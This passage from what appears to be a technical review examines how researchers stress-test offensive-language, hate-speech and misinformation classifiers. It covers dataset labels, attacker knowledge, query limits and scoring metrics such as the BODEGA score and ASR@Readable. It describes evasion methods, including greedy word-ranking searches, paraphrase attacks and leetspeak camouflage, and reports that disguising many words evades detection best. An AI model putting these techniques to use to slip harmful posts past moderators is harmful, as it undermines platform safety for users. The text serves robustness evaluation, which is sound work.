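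In the hyperpartisan news data, the classifier's only cue is style. Przybyła and colleagues' example of a non-credible article, from the website Crooks and Liars, mocks Fox News as "Faux". A classifier could learn that partisan writers in general use mocking nicknames, or it could learn the habits of one website. Only the first would help it classify articles from an unfamiliar outlet. A researcher can test which it learned by keeping every outlet in the attack texts out of the training data, much as BODEGA does with the *Charlie Hebdo* threads.

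How researchers find offensive texts also affects what share of a dataset is offensive, which matters for estimating precision on a real platform. The realistic share is uncertain. Rosenthal and colleagues write that less than 3% of randomly selected tweets are offensive, yet their models labelled 16% of SOLID's training tweets offensive. In OffensEval 2020's Turkish dataset, which was collected without searching for offensive words, 19% of tweets were offensive. The languages and methods differ, so a platform would do better to measure its own share than to use any of these figures.

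### Disputed and unchecked labels

The first two crowdworkers to label an OLID tweet agreed only about 60% of the time. This figure overstates the disagreement about offensiveness, because Zampieri and colleagues counted a match only when both workers also agreed on the type and target of the offence. Still, a third worker's vote decided the labels of the remaining 40% or so.

Researchers often report agreement as kappa, which corrects for matches that would happen by chance:

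kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when two people agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. Suppose each person labels 30% of tweets offensive. If they chose at random at that rate, they would agree on 0.3² + 0.7², or 58%, of the tweets. If they actually agree on 85%, kappa is (0.85 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.64.

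For OLID, five annotators reached a kappa of 0.83 in a trial round, but Zampieri and colleagues calculated it on only 21 of the trial's 300 tweets. SOLID's agreement figure of 0.988 comes from 48 tweets that the models had already predicted to be offensive. It is not comparable with OLID's kappa because the formula Rosenthal and colleagues give does not correct for chance, although the OffensEval 2020 report calls the same number a kappa. After the agreement check on those 48 tweets, one person labelled each remaining tweet.

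HateCheck has the clearest labels, with a kappa of 0.93 across all 3,901 original cases. Röttger and colleagues kept the labels clear partly by excluding contentious material. They left out humour because their interviewees disagreed about when a joke is hateful, and they removed 173 cases because annotators disputed either those cases or others from the same templates. HateCheck is therefore a weak test of how models handle borderline posts, which are likely to be common on a real platform.

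A wrong label can make a correct prediction count as a failure. Suppose a dataset labels "That was a wicked goal" offensive and the classifier predicts the same. If a program changes "wicked" to "great" and the classifier then predicts "not offensive", the test records a successful attack, even though the new prediction is correct. SOLID gives some idea of how common doubtful labels can be when nobody checks them. Of 278 tweets that its models had rated harmless with low confidence, people judged 145 to be offensive. If a dataset includes each annotator's label, a tester can repeat the analysis on only the texts that annotators agreed about and see whether the attack success rate changes.

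### Topic, age and language

In tests by Huertas-García and colleagues, BERT had a macro-F1 of 0.97 on unaltered Constraint texts and 0.78 on OLID. Part of the reason may be that Constraint covers only COVID-19, and false posts on a single subject can share vocabulary. The evidence of this problem is stronger for hate speech. Röttger and colleagues cite studies that found topic and author biases in hate-speech datasets, and others in which models trained on one dataset did poorly on another. A classifier trained on COVID-19 posts could easily do poorly on claims about an election too, and testing it only on Constraint would not reveal this.

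Labels for old events can also go out of date. One rumour thread in BODEGA opens with reports that the *Charlie Hebdo* suspects had been killed. Its label is non-credible because the original post had no reliable source at the time. French police had killed them, and a language model trained on later text may well have learned this. If such a model labels the thread credible, its answer counts as an error even though the claim is true. If an attack leads the model to that answer, it is hard to say whether the altered words misled it or prompted it to use information from its training. The 2015 label still makes sense for a classifier that relies only on how a thread is written.

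Most of the datasets are in English. Röttger and colleagues limited HateCheck to English partly because most hate speech classifiers were for English. Its successor, *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), has up to 27 functional tests in each of ten languages. *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023) reports a total of 36,582 cases, all written by native-speaking experts. The experts could not just translate the English tests. Reclaimed slurs had no direct equivalent in most of the languages, and Arabic and Mandarin needed different spelling tests because they do not use the Latin alphabet.

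A disguise that works in English may therefore have no counterpart elsewhere, and other languages allow disguises that English does not. The Chinese posts in EvoHarmBench, for example, include words split into the components of their written characters. Tokenisation also varies by language. Zampieri and colleagues note in their 2020 report that multilingual BERT does not segment Arabic words and mishandles a Danish spelling variant. The report also covers test sets in Arabic, Danish, Greek and Turkish, all labelled under OLID's scheme, which allows a like-for-like comparison between languages, although the Danish set has only 41 offensive texts.

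### Test texts that a model has already seen

Large language models train on vast amounts of web text, and several of these datasets have been public since 2020 or earlier. HateCheck's cases and labels, for example, are on GitHub. A model could therefore have been trained on the test texts and even their labels, though public availability does not prove that any particular model was.

Some overlaps with pretraining data are easier to establish. BERT's pretraining text included Wikipedia, which also supplied FEVER's evidence, so BERT may have been trained on some of that evidence, though not on FEVER's labels. FEVER's organisers keep the labels of their final test set private, which should keep those labels out of pretraining data. But Przybyła and colleagues needed labels, so they took their attack texts from the development set, whose labels are public.

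The propaganda set carries a greater risk. The competition's organisers released only the training articles, so BODEGA's attack sentences come from those. Anyone who uses these sentences to attack a downloaded classifier trained on the full competition data will be testing it on its own training data. BODEGA's own classifiers avoid this because Przybyła and colleagues divided the articles before training.

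Prior exposure to the test data could distort a robustness test in either direction. A model that has memorised a text and its label will classify the original correctly but may fail on the altered version, which exaggerates the effect of the attack. It might also recognise the original in a slightly altered version and look more robust than it would on a new post. A sensible check is to write a few dozen new texts of the same kind, attack them in the same way and compare the results.

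### How many texts are left to attack

Many test sets are smaller than they appear, because an attack can only overturn answers that were right to begin with. The winning OffensEval 2019 classifier recognised 61% of OLID's 240 offensive test tweets in the study by Rusert and colleagues, or about 146. If an attack succeeds on a share p of n texts, the approximate 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

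With 146 tweets and a success rate of 50%, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way. A 5-point difference between two attacks could easily be due to chance, although comparing both on the same tweets reduces the uncertainty.

BODEGA's propaganda set has a similar limit. If 29% of its 416 attack sentences contain propaganda, an attacker trying to hide propaganda has at most about 122 to use, and fewer if the classifier misses some. The margin of error is then 9 points. For the 41 offensive texts in the Danish test set, it is 15 points, which is too wide for most comparisons.

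The formula gives too small a margin for HateCheck because the test cases are not independent. Röttger and colleagues generated most of them from 460 templates by inserting the names of different groups or different slurs. A classifier that fails on a template for one group will often fail on it for the others, so seven errors may reflect a single weakness. Counting the templates on which a classifier fails gives a better idea of how many different problems it has.

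### Matching the dataset to the question

First, a dataset's labels must measure what the researcher wants to make a claim about. An adversarial attack on a hyperpartisan-news classifier cannot support a claim about detecting lies, and OLID is poorly suited to claims about hate speech. The table lists the most suitable dataset for several common research questions.

| Question | Dataset | What to add |
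|---|---|---|
| How easily can people hide insults and swearing in tweets? | OLID | SOLID's hard tweets, reported separately |
| How well does a classifier for Wikipedia comments withstand rewording? | Jigsaw | The labels counted as offensive |
| Which kinds of hateful sentence does a classifier miss? | HateCheck, or its multilingual successor | Results for each functional test |
| Does a defence wrongly flag harmless posts? | OLID's 620 harmless test tweets and HateCheck's harmless contrasts | Harmless posts with the same disguises |
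| Can a classifier handle texts that people wrote to fool a model? | DynaHate | New texts aimed at the current classifier |
| Does camouflage hide false news about COVID-19? | Constraint | Texts on another subject |
| Can small edits hide a partisan outlet's style? | Hyperpartisan news | Outlets absent from training |
| Can small edits hide manipulative wording? | Propaganda sentences | A check that the manipulation is still there |
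| Can a classifier still compare an altered claim with evidence? | FEVER | A check that the evidence still settles the claim |
| Does a rumour classifier hold up on an unfamiliar event? | Rumour threads | A more recent event |

If time allows, the test is worth repeating on a second dataset with a different weakness. For hate speech, HateCheck pairs well with OLID if the researcher uses only OLID's group-targeted tweets. OLID contains real posts with disputed labels, while HateCheck contains invented sentences with clear ones. An attack that works on both is unlikely to depend on OLID's search terms or HateCheck's templates. None of these datasets is enough to show what would happen on a particular platform today. That requires a sample of recent posts from the platform, labelled under its current rules.

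## Choosing an attacker and a score

After picking a dataset, a researcher must decide what the simulated attacker knows, what it is trying to achieve, how many attempts it gets, how it alters the text, and how to score the result. These decisions can matter as much as the choice of classifier. Rusert and colleagues, for example, used a surrogate classifier to prepare altered tweets. The surrogate's own accuracy on those tweets fell close to zero, but the winner of OffensEval 2019 still recognised 44% of the offensive tweets prepared on one surrogate, compared with 61% before the alterations.

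### What the attacker knows

| What the attacker has | What the attacker can do with it | Closest real situation |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Calculate which words affect the answer most | A classifier that anyone can download |
| A score for each text | See whether a change helped, even if the decision stays the same | A moderation service that returns probabilities |
| Only the decision | See whether a text got through | A platform that blocks or accepts each post at once |
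| Only a surrogate classifier | Prepare texts on the stand-in and hope they transfer | A platform that gives no usable feedback |

Researchers call the first row a white-box attack. They call an attack "black-box" when only the model's outputs are visible, but the term covers attacks that give the attacker very different amounts of information. Rusert and colleagues apply it to the surrogate, which returns scores, although their attacker learns nothing from the classifier it is trying to evade. Przybyła and colleagues call their setting grey-box. Their attacker receives the decision, the score, a general description of the model's architecture and the training data, but not the weights. They reason that a platform is unlikely to publish its model, but that an attacker could guess the general design because so many developers build on the same few language models. Since papers use these labels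 differently, a write-up should list exactly what the attacker receives.

Seeing the classifier's score, and not just its decision, helps an attacker a lot. Suppose one change to an insult lowers the classifier's probability that it is offensive from 0.82 to 0.60. An attacker who sees the score keeps the change and looks for another, while one who sees only the decision gets "offensive" both times and can't tell that the change helped.

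In *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models*, Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2024) gave their program access to the classifier's scores so that platforms could use it to test their own classifiers but most attackers, who see only whether a post was accepted, could not. This is a sensible precaution, but the program probably succeeds more often than a real user would with the same number of attempts.

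In EvoHarmBench, by contrast, Jian and colleagues give the attacker the moderator's decision and a written reason for it. A blocked user would not normally see such a detailed reason, so the results apply to an unusually well-informed attacker.

### What counts as success

An untargeted attack succeeds whenever the classifier's answer changes, while a targeted attack must change it in the direction the attacker wants. In moderation, that usually means getting the classifier to accept a harmful text it had previously flagged.

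Untargeted tests are simpler to run, but they include changes that few authors would want to make to their own posts. The propaganda set in BODEGA has 293 credible sentences and only 123 non-credible ones, so most of an untargeted test on it measures whether a program can get harmless sentences flagged. Przybyła and colleagues also count any change of answer in their untargeted tests, including changes from wrong to right, which do not meet the formal definition of an adversarial example.

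The choice between an untargeted and a targeted test can considerably change how robust a model looks. On rumours, the best attack on BERT had a BODEGA score (explained below) of 0.20 in the untargeted test and 0.39 in the targeted one. On fact-checking, the best attack's score fell from 0.53 to 0.41, so BERT looked more robust in the targeted test. The targeted score is the relevant one for studying whether harmful posts get through.

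### How many queries the attacker gets

Platforms do not disclose how many posts a user may submit, but Przybyła, McGill and Saggion cite estimates of 10 to 100 a day. They allowed their attackers 50 queries per text. *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (Lewoniewski, Stolarski and colleagues, 2024) reproduces earlier results in which BERT-ATTACK, a widely used word-replacement program, changed BERT's answer on 96% of hyperpartisan news articles, using an average of 648 queries per article. With 50 queries, it changed no answers.

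The query limit can also change which attack performs best. Przybyła, McGill and Saggion compared attack programs at limits of 10, 50, 100 and 250 queries. Their own program, TREPAT, did best at limits up to 100, but at 250 a program designed for unlimited queries had an advantage. Reporting results at several limits lets a platform use those for the limit closest to its own.

Lewoniewski and colleagues do not report query counts for their final attacks because they had difficulty recording them. Their results show that successful alterations exist, but not whether a user could find them before running out of attempts. A limit on attempts matters less if the attacker has a good surrogate model, which they can query any number of times without being detected by the platform.

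### How programs alter text

| What the program alters | A version of "That doctor is a turnip" | Typical fault |
|---|---|---|
| Characters | "That doctor is a tunrip" | The text looks odd, and a spelling corrector may undo the change |
| Words | "That doctor is a cabbage" | The new word has a different meaning or strength |
| Whole sentence | "As a doctor, he has the wits of a root vegetable" | Details disappear, or new ones creep in |

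Character programs such as DeepWordBug swap, add, remove or replace letters so that an important word becomes one the classifier does not know. Word programs differ mainly in where they find replacements. PWWS takes synonyms from WordNet, an electronic thesaurus, while BERT-ATTACK uses words that BERT predicts would fit the sentence. A word that fits is not always a synonym. Both "hot" and "cold" fit "The soup is ...", so a program of this type can easily reverse the meaning of a statement.

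Sentence-level attack programs paraphrase the text as a whole. SCPN, an older program, generates about a dozen paraphrases without guidance from the classifier's scores. TREPAT gets paraphrases from a large language model and breaks them into small changes. In one example, the model turns "The recent rise of food prices is resulting in widespread discontent" into "The recent surge in food prices has caused widespread unease". TREPAT can try replacing only "rise of" with "surge in", then also replace "is resulting in" with "has caused", and stop before using the whole paraphrase.

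Many word-replacement programs use the same basic search:

1. Submit the original text and record its score.
2. Remove or hide one word at a time, and rank the words by how far the score falls without them.
3. Take the word at the top of the ranking and try replacements for it.
4. Stop when the answer changes. If no replacement changes it, keep the one that lowered the score most and move to the next word.

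In "That doctor is a turnip", hiding "doctor" might lower the probability of "offensive" from 0.82 to 0.79, while hiding "turnip" might lower it to 0.21, so the program would start with "turnip". Ranking takes one query per word, or five for this sentence. Articles in the hyperpartisan news set average about 709 words, which is why BERT-ATTACK used up its 50 queries before it could change anything.

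The search is greedy. It makes the change that looks best at each step and does not go back. Rusert and colleagues note that such a search can miss offence that comes from a combination of words. TREPAT instead uses a beam search, which keeps the five most promising versions at each stage so that an early choice does not rule out a better combination.

This loop produced the change from "Despite" to "Given" in the propaganda sentence that Przybyła and colleagues report. BERT-ATTACK tested 26 versions of the sentence before this change lowered the probability of propaganda from 94.76% to 45.35%. If the 26 include one ranking query for each of the sentence's 23 words, only a few tested replacements.

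The search stops as soon as the classifier's answer changes, so the final text often scores close to the threshold. A platform that flagged propaganda at 0.4 instead of 0.5 would still catch the "Given" version, although an attacker who knew about the lower threshold would keep searching.

An attack program's settings also affect its results, so two studies can correctly report different results for "BERT-ATTACK" on the same classifier. Lewoniewski and colleagues doubled the number of replacements that BERT-ATTACK could try for each word, from 36 to 72, and relaxed the requirement that they fit the context. On propaganda sentences, its success rate against BERT rose from 69% to 80%, and the average number of queries from 80 to 114. They then tried a more thorough ranking that tests 36 replacements for every word instead of just hiding it. For the 23-word "Despite" sentence, that would take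 828 queries before the first change.

### Accuracy drop and attack success rate

The simplest score compares the classifier's performance before and after the attack:

accuracy drop = accuracy on original texts − accuracy on altered texts

Rusert and colleagues calculate accuracy on offensive tweets only, so their accuracy figures measure recall. When they used an ensemble of older neural networks to craft the attack, the OffensEval winner's recall fell from 61% to 44%. The same result can look mild or severe depending on how a report presents it.

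| Way of reporting the result | Calculation | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Drop in recall | 61 − 44 | 17 points |
| Relative drop in recall | 17 / 61 | 28% |
| Drop in accuracy over all 860 test tweets, if the harmless ones stay unaltered | 17 × 240 / 860 | 4.7 points |
| Offensive tweets that get through after the attack | 100 − 44 | 56% |

The last figure is the most alarming, but 39 of its 56 points come from tweets that the classifier missed before the attack. The relative drop best describes the attack's effect because it measures the lost recall as a share of the original recall. On SOLID, tweets altered using the same surrogate lowered the classifier's recall by 33 points, almost twice as many as on OLID. But recall on SOLID started at 96%, so the relative drop was 34%, only slightly more than on OLID.

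The attack success rate is the share of attacked texts on which the answer changed as the attacker wanted:

attack success rate = answers changed as wanted / texts attacked

If the attacker alters only texts that the classifier got right, the attack success rate is usually close to the relative drop in accuracy. The two differ when an alteration makes a previously missed text easier to catch. Rusert and colleagues found that inserting a space after every character raised the OffensEval winner's recall by 6 points, probably because its preprocessing rejoined the letters. The accuracy drop subtracts such gains from the losses, while the attack success rate counts only the losses. Researchers should report whether they also attacked texts the classifier had already missed, since that choice alone can change the success rate substantially.

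Neither score measures how the attack changed the text, so a program that replaced every insult with "Good morning" would get a perfect result on both.

### The BODEGA score

One common solution is to set a minimum similarity between the original and the altered text and count only the attacks that meet it. Przybyła and colleagues object that there is no easy way to choose the minimum, particularly for a property as subtle as credibility. They reverse the procedure. An attack must first change the answer, and its score then depends on how similar the texts are:

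BODEGA score = confusion × semantic similarity × character similarity

Confusion is 1 if the answer changed and 0 if it did not. Semantic similarity comes from BLEURT, a model that learned to estimate how closely one sentence matches the meaning of another. Character similarity uses the Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of single-character additions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other. For texts a and b,

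character similarity = 1 − Levenshtein distance(a, b) / length of the longer text

Turning "Despite" into "Given" takes six edits: delete "D", "e" and "s", change "p" to "G" and "t" to "v", and add "n". The original sentence has 131 characters, including spaces and punctuation, so the character similarity is 1 − 6/131, or about 0.954. If BLEURT rated the two sentences 0.80 for meaning, a value invented here for illustration, the BODEGA score would be 1 × 0.80 × 0.954, or about 0.76. The BODEGA score would be the same if the probability of propaganda had fallen to 1%, because the confusion score depends only on whether the answer changed.

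An attack's total score is its average over all the texts, with failed attempts counted as 0. An average of 0.45 could come from a program that changes the classifier's answer on half the texts with excellent alterations scoring 0.90, or from one that changes it on every text with poor alterations scoring 0.45. These are different threats, so a report needs to give the confusion, semantic and character scores alongside the total.

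The choice of score can reverse the ranking of two attacks. On hyperpartisan news, SCPN changed 82% of the answers, averaged over four victim classifiers, while DeepWordBug changed 33%, so SCPN is much stronger by attack success rate. But SCPN's altered articles had a semantic similarity of only 0.09 and a character similarity of 0.02 to the originals, which gives it a BODEGA score of 0.00 after rounding, compared with 0.25 for DeepWordBug.

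The low score is fair here. Even two unrelated English articles of the same length would normally share more letters in the same order than a similarity of 0.02 implies, so SCPN probably returned texts far shorter than the articles. A partisan author would gain little from getting such a text past a filter. SCPN's 82% shows that the classifiers change their predictions when most of an article is removed, but a robust classifier might reasonably do the same.

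### How character similarity misjudges paraphrases

Character similarity works well for disguised letters, where a small distance usually means that a reader can still recognise the word. It is a poor guide to meaning. Compare two alterations of "The bridge is not safe":

| Altered text | Edits | Character similarity | Same meaning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The bridge is now safe" | 1 | 0.95 | No |
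| "The bridge is unsafe" | 4 | 0.82 | Yes |

The semantic score is meant to correct this ranking, but it can do so only if it outweighs the character score. This puts faithful paraphrases that use different words at a disadvantage.

This happened when Przybyła, McGill and Saggion compared TREPAT with BERT-ATTACK on propaganda sentences. Both programs had a BODEGA score of 0.2307 against BERT. TREPAT changed more of BERT's answers (39%, compared with 35% for BERT-ATTACK) and had almost the same semantic similarity, but its character similarity was lower (0.82, compared with 0.92). Multiplying only the average confusion and semantic scores would put TREPAT slightly ahead, with about 0.28 compared with 0.25.

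Two linguists also compared altered texts from TREPAT and from the strongest rival program for each task and classifier, without knowing which was which. On propaganda, they preferred TREPAT's text for meaning in 64% of cases. In one text, BERT-ATTACK had replaced the newspaper name "Guardian" with "forward". The edit changed only a few characters, but it removed the source and made the sentence ungrammatical.

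The linguists' preferences support the claim of bias but have limits. When both made a clear choice, they agreed 75% of the time on meaning and only 63% on naturalness, compared with about 50% expected by chance. They also chose between two altered texts, so even the one they preferred may have lost the original meaning.

Another possible case comes from the CheckThat! competition for attack programs. In their overview, Przybyła and colleagues report that a program that replaced letters with look-alikes came last on the official BODEGA ranking but ranked high when people judged whether its texts kept their content. This is weaker evidence of bias, because the program may have come last because it changed few of the classifiers' answers. The judges saw only successful attacks, so their ratings don't reflect how often it failed.

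### Why a high semantic score can be wrong

BLEURT compares single sentences, but many attacked texts are longer. Przybyła and colleagues therefore match sentences between the original and altered texts, score each pair and average the scores. Suppose an attack reverses the meaning of one sentence in a 20-sentence article, and BLEURT gives that pair 0.2 and every other pair 1. The article's semantic score is (19 + 0.2)/20, or 0.96, even if the reversed sentence stated the article's main claim.

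The same problem is worse in fact-checking, where the program scores the claim and its evidence separately and averages the two scores. If an attack leaves the evidence unchanged but alters the claim so much that BLEURT gives it 0.6, the average is still about 0.8. The unchanged evidence therefore hides the damage to the claim, which matters because the classifier's task depends on the claim matching the evidence.

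The CheckThat! organisers manually evaluated attacks on the fact-checking task because small changes to its texts can alter the correct label. They took 100 successful attacks from each of the six teams. One participant and one organiser judged whether each altered text preserved the meaning, changed it or made no sense, and another organiser settled disagreements.

In a study by Lewoniewski and colleagues, the automatic semantic scores ranged from 0.68 to 0.86, but the judges found that only 11% of the texts preserved the meaning. When the team examined some of its altered sentences, about half introduced false information, as when "Teck was a professional athlete" became "Teck was a professional maid". About a quarter reversed the original meaning, as when "Grease did not have a soundtrack" became "Grease did include a soundtrack". The film does have a soundtrack, so this change turned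 a false claim into a true one, but the test still counts the classifier's correct new answer as a successful attack.

In an earlier check with a much more favourable result, Przybyła and colleagues judged that 82.5% of 80 BERT-ATTACK alterations kept enough of the original meaning. But they selected the 20 alterations with the highest BODEGA scores in each of four tasks, whereas the competition's judges saw a random sample of successful attacks. Przybyła's team also accepted a changed meaning in a minor sentence if the rest of a long text carried the original message. Even among these high-scoring alterations, 5 of the 20 fact-checking texts and 8 of the 20 rumour threads had changed so much that the original label might no longer apply. The 82.5% figure therefore should not be applied to an attack's whole output.

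### ASR@Readable

Jian and colleagues designed ASR@Readable for heavily disguised and coded posts, which may share few characters with the originals. A language model compares each rewritten post with its original and gives a score from 0 to 1 for how well a person could still recognise the harmful intent. If b is 1 when the moderator lets the post through and 0 otherwise, and c is the comparison score, then

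ASR@Readable = number of posts with b = 1 and c ≥ 0.5 / all posts

This avoids the penalty for paraphrase and gives no credit for making a post harmless. Despite its name, it measures whether the intent survives, not how easy the text is to read. It also treats a post that barely reaches 0.5 the same as one with a perfect score.

ASR@Readable includes posts that the moderator would have missed anyway. The leading commercial models missed an average of 38% of EvoHarmBench's posts before the program rewrote them, partly because real users had already disguised those posts. ASR@Readable is therefore more like the 56% in the table above than the 28%, and it should be reported with the miss rate before rewriting to show how much the rewriting added.

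Jian and colleagues checked the comparison score on 438 rewritten posts that had passed moderation. People judged 83.8% of the posts scoring 0.5 or higher to be still harmful. But only 64.0% of the posts that people considered harmful reached that threshold, and its overall accuracy was 60.7%, compared with 81.3% for labeling every post harmful. The published counts need some caution because the table has 272 posts at or above the threshold, while the sampling method allows at most 260.

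ASR@Readable can overstate how often people would count an attack as successful, although Jian and colleagues conclude that it is a conservative lower bound. Their sample deliberately included equal numbers of posts from above and below the threshold, whereas a strong attack produces mostly posts above it. Suppose ASR@Readable is 80% and 16% of those successes are false, as in the sample. About 13 percentage points should then be subtracted. People judged 77% of the sampled posts below the threshold harmful, so to offset that subtraction, about 17 of the remaining 20 points would have to be posts below the threshold that got past the moderator. If the moderator blocked more than about 3% of all the posts, 80% would be too high.

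Using the same language model to rewrite the posts and score them also risks shared mistakes. The model could write a metaphor that most readers would not understand and then score it as clear. Jian and colleagues acknowledge that relying on language models may bias the evaluation.

### Checking successful attacks by hand

A random sample of successful attacks is enough for a useful human check. The CheckThat! organisers expected one person to judge 100 pairs in about an hour. The sample has to be random because the highest-scoring alterations are the most likely to look good.

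The judges need to answer three separate questions. They should relabel the altered text under the dataset's original instructions, without seeing the old label. They should say whether the meaning is the same, because a text can remain offensive while insulting someone else. And they should rate how easy it is to read, preferably with some unaltered texts mixed in for comparison, because many ordinary tweets are hard to read too.

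The confirmed success rate is the attack success rate multiplied by the share of sampled successes that pass the check. The two final attacks of Lewoniewski and colleagues changed 93% and 100% of the answers from the fact-checking classifier used for the manual evaluation. If only 11% of the successes kept their meaning, the confirmed rate is about 10 or 11%, with a margin of error of roughly 6 points for a sample of 100. Requiring only that the correct label stay the same might raise the rate, since some texts change their meaning without changing their label.

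## Testing both tasks with camouflaged words

An attack program can disguise the important words in a text by fixed rules, without consulting a classifier. Testers can then give every classifier the same altered text, so the test takes little compute and is easy to repeat. Huertas-García and colleagues tested word camouflage this way, applying the same rules to offensive tweets and to false news about COVID-19. They then trained new classifiers on camouflaged text and repeated the test.

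### The models and the disguises

The researchers fine-tuned one model of each Transformer type. BERT, the encoder-only model, has about 110 million parameters (adjustable weights). mBART, a multilingual encoder-decoder model from Facebook, has over 610 million. Pythia-410M, a decoder-only model from the research group EleutherAI, has 410 million. The researchers trained two classifiers from each model, one on OLID (which the paper calls OffensEval) and one on Constraint. mBART had learned partly by repairing corrupted text, which the researchers thought might help it cope with camouflage.

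A Python package called pyleetspeak did the disguising. It looks for the keywords that matter most to a text's meaning, then alters them in up to three ways:

- leetspeak, which replaces letters with similar digits or symbols, as in "l1br4ry";
- inserted punctuation, as in "l-i-b-r-a-r-y";
- syllable inversion, which reorders the parts of a word, as in "bra-li-ry".

Level 1 uses only simple leetspeak. Level 2 adds punctuation, altered consonants and look-alike letters from other alphabets. Level 3 adds mathematical symbols, more punctuation and syllable inversion. (The paper's description of Level 2 also mentions simple inversions, but its list of settings includes them only at Level 3.) Each level comes in a light version, which alters about 15% of the words in a text, and a heavy version, which alters about 65%. The researchers applied each version to 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the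 test texts, which produced 30 altered test sets in addition to the original.

The 15% and 65% are approximate because the program actually limits camouflage to a maximum of 5 or 20 keywords per text. This matters for Constraint because its false posts are shorter than its real ones. *Fighting an Infodemic* (Patwa, Sharma and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the dataset, reports averages of about 22 and 32 words. Twenty keywords would be 92% of an average false post but 63% of an average real one. The false posts were therefore probably camouflaged more heavily, though the true gap is uncertain because the program may find fewer than 20 keywords in a short post.

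As an outside check, the researchers also altered the test texts with AugLy, a library from Meta. Papakipos and Bitton (2022), in *AugLy*, describe its alterations as modelled on what people do to content online. Most of its 16 text alterations work on characters, such as inserting punctuation or invisible characters and changing fonts. AugLy picks words at random, whereas pyleetspeak picks keywords. But both programs swap letters for look-alikes and insert punctuation, so AugLy tests the models on somewhat unfamiliar camouflage rather than a completely new kind of attack.

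### What the ordinary classifiers lost

The table shows the results for classifiers trained only on unaltered text. Each pair of percentages gives the loss under light and heavy camouflage.

| Classifier | Macro-F1 on unaltered text | Loss at Level 1 | Loss at Level 2 | Loss at Level 3 | Loss with AugLy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, OLID | 0.778 | 2%, 6% | 6%, 13% | 7%, 14% | 10% |
| mBART, OLID | 0.744 | 6%, 12% | 7%, 15% | 7%, 14% | 7% |
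| Pythia, OLID | 0.719 | 7%, 15% | 8%, 16% | 8%, 16% | 11% |
| BERT, Constraint | 0.968 | 4%, 14% | 7%, 17% | 11%, 21% | 9% |
| mBART, Constraint | 0.957 | 5%, 20% | 7%, 24% | 10%, 26% | 9% |
| Pythia, Constraint | 0.938 | 4%, 10% | 8%, 15% | 7%, 16% | 7% |

The number of disguised words mattered more than the sophistication of the disguise. In five of the six rows, heavy camouflage at Level 1 reduced performance more than light camouflage at Level 3. For Pythia on OLID, moving from Level 1 to Level 3 added only one percentage point to the performance loss, while disguising more words roughly doubled it. Someone who replaces a few letters in most words may evade detection better than someone who disguises a few words elaborately, though the post will look stranger.

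mBART's practice at repairing text did not protect it on Constraint, where it had the largest loss in the study. BERT lost the least on OLID at Level 1. One possible reason is that this version of BERT converts text to lower case and strips accents before splitting it into tokens, which undoes some disguises. It had no such advantage over Pythia on Constraint, however.

Huertas-García and colleagues do not give a formula for the losses, but they describe them as percentage reductions compared with performance on the original test set. The natural reading is that they are relative:

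score on altered text = score on unaltered text × (1 − loss)

BERT's 14% loss on OLID, taken as relative to its original score, lowers that score from 0.778 to about 0.67. If the loss were 14 percentage points, the score would fall to 0.64. The two readings differ less on Constraint, where BERT would fall to about 0.76 either way, because its original score is close to 1 and a percentage of it is almost the same as that many points.

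The paper also does not state whether each percentage in the table is an average of five tests, with between 10% and 100% of the texts camouflaged, or the result for 100% alone. This ambiguity could matter more than the first. The five shares average 52%, so if losses grow in proportion to the share of camouflaged texts, an average would be only about half the loss at full camouflage. mBART's 26% loss on Constraint would then mean a loss of roughly 50% at full camouflage. Anyone who repeats the study should report the 100% tests separately.

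The paper's text also doesn't match its tables for mBART on OLID. The results section gives mBART's largest loss as 10% at Level 3 and the abstract gives 14%, but the table lists 14% at Level 3 and 15% at Level 2. The results section also describes mBART's decline on OLID as the least drastic of the three models, although its average loss was 10% and BERT's was 8%. The introduction gives the largest loss in offensive-language detection as 14%, but the abstract and the table both give 16% for Pythia. The table figures are safer to cite because the printed averages match the individual losses.

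### A lower score does not show that posts got through

The program camouflaged texts from both classes, so harmless tweets and real news received the same disguises as offensive tweets and false news. The classifier's macro-F1 falls if a disguised insult gets through, but it also falls if a disguised harmless tweet gets flagged. Here are two invented outcomes for OLID's 860 test tweets:

| Invented outcome | Offensive tweets caught, of 240 | Harmless tweets flagged, of 620 | Macro-F1 |
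|---|---|---|---|
| No camouflage | 165 | 75 | 0.78 |
| Camouflage hides offence | 105 | 75 | 0.67 |
| Camouflage looks suspicious | 165 | 180 | 0.67 |

Both altered outcomes resemble BERT's result at Level 3. In the first, the filter misses 60 more offensive tweets. In the second, it misses no additional ones, and the whole loss comes from wrongly flagging harmless tweets that are oddly written. A platform would respond to them in opposite ways, for example by lowering its threshold in the first case and raising it in the second.

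On Constraint, it is particularly plausible that camouflage makes a text look suspicious to the classifier. Patwa and colleagues took the real news from the verified Twitter accounts of 14 official and news sources, such as the World Health Organization, and the false news from social media and fact-checking sites. Official accounts rarely write words like "v4cc1ne", so a classifier trained on these texts could learn that strange characters never appear in real news and label every camouflaged post false. Camouflage would then make false news easier to catch. The published averages are not enough to determine whether this happened. To show that camouflage helps offensive or false texts evade detection, a study has to report the recall on those texts before and after the alteration.

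### Training on camouflaged text

In the second half of the study, Huertas-García and colleagues tried adversarial training. They trained new versions of each classifier with 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the training texts camouflaged, drawing the disguises at random from all three levels. In static training, they camouflaged the texts once, before training began. In dynamic training, they camouflaged the texts during training, so the disguises could vary as it progressed, but this takes more computation. The five percentages and two methods produced ten camouflage-trained versions of each model per dataset, or 60 in all.

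The table compares some of them with the ordinary classifiers. The scores on altered text are estimates from the formula above, with the reported loss in brackets. "Hardest" means heavy camouflage at Level 3.

| Classifier | Training | Unaltered | Hardest camouflage | AugLy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, OLID | Ordinary | 0.778 | 0.67 (14%) | 0.70 (10%) |
| | 75% dynamic | 0.795 | 0.72 (9%) | 0.74 (7%) |
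| mBART, OLID | Ordinary | 0.744 | 0.64 (14%) | 0.69 (7%) |
| | 50% static | 0.729 | 0.66 (10%) | 0.62 (15%) |
| | 100% dynamic | 0.649 | 0.62 (5%) | 0.62 (5%) |
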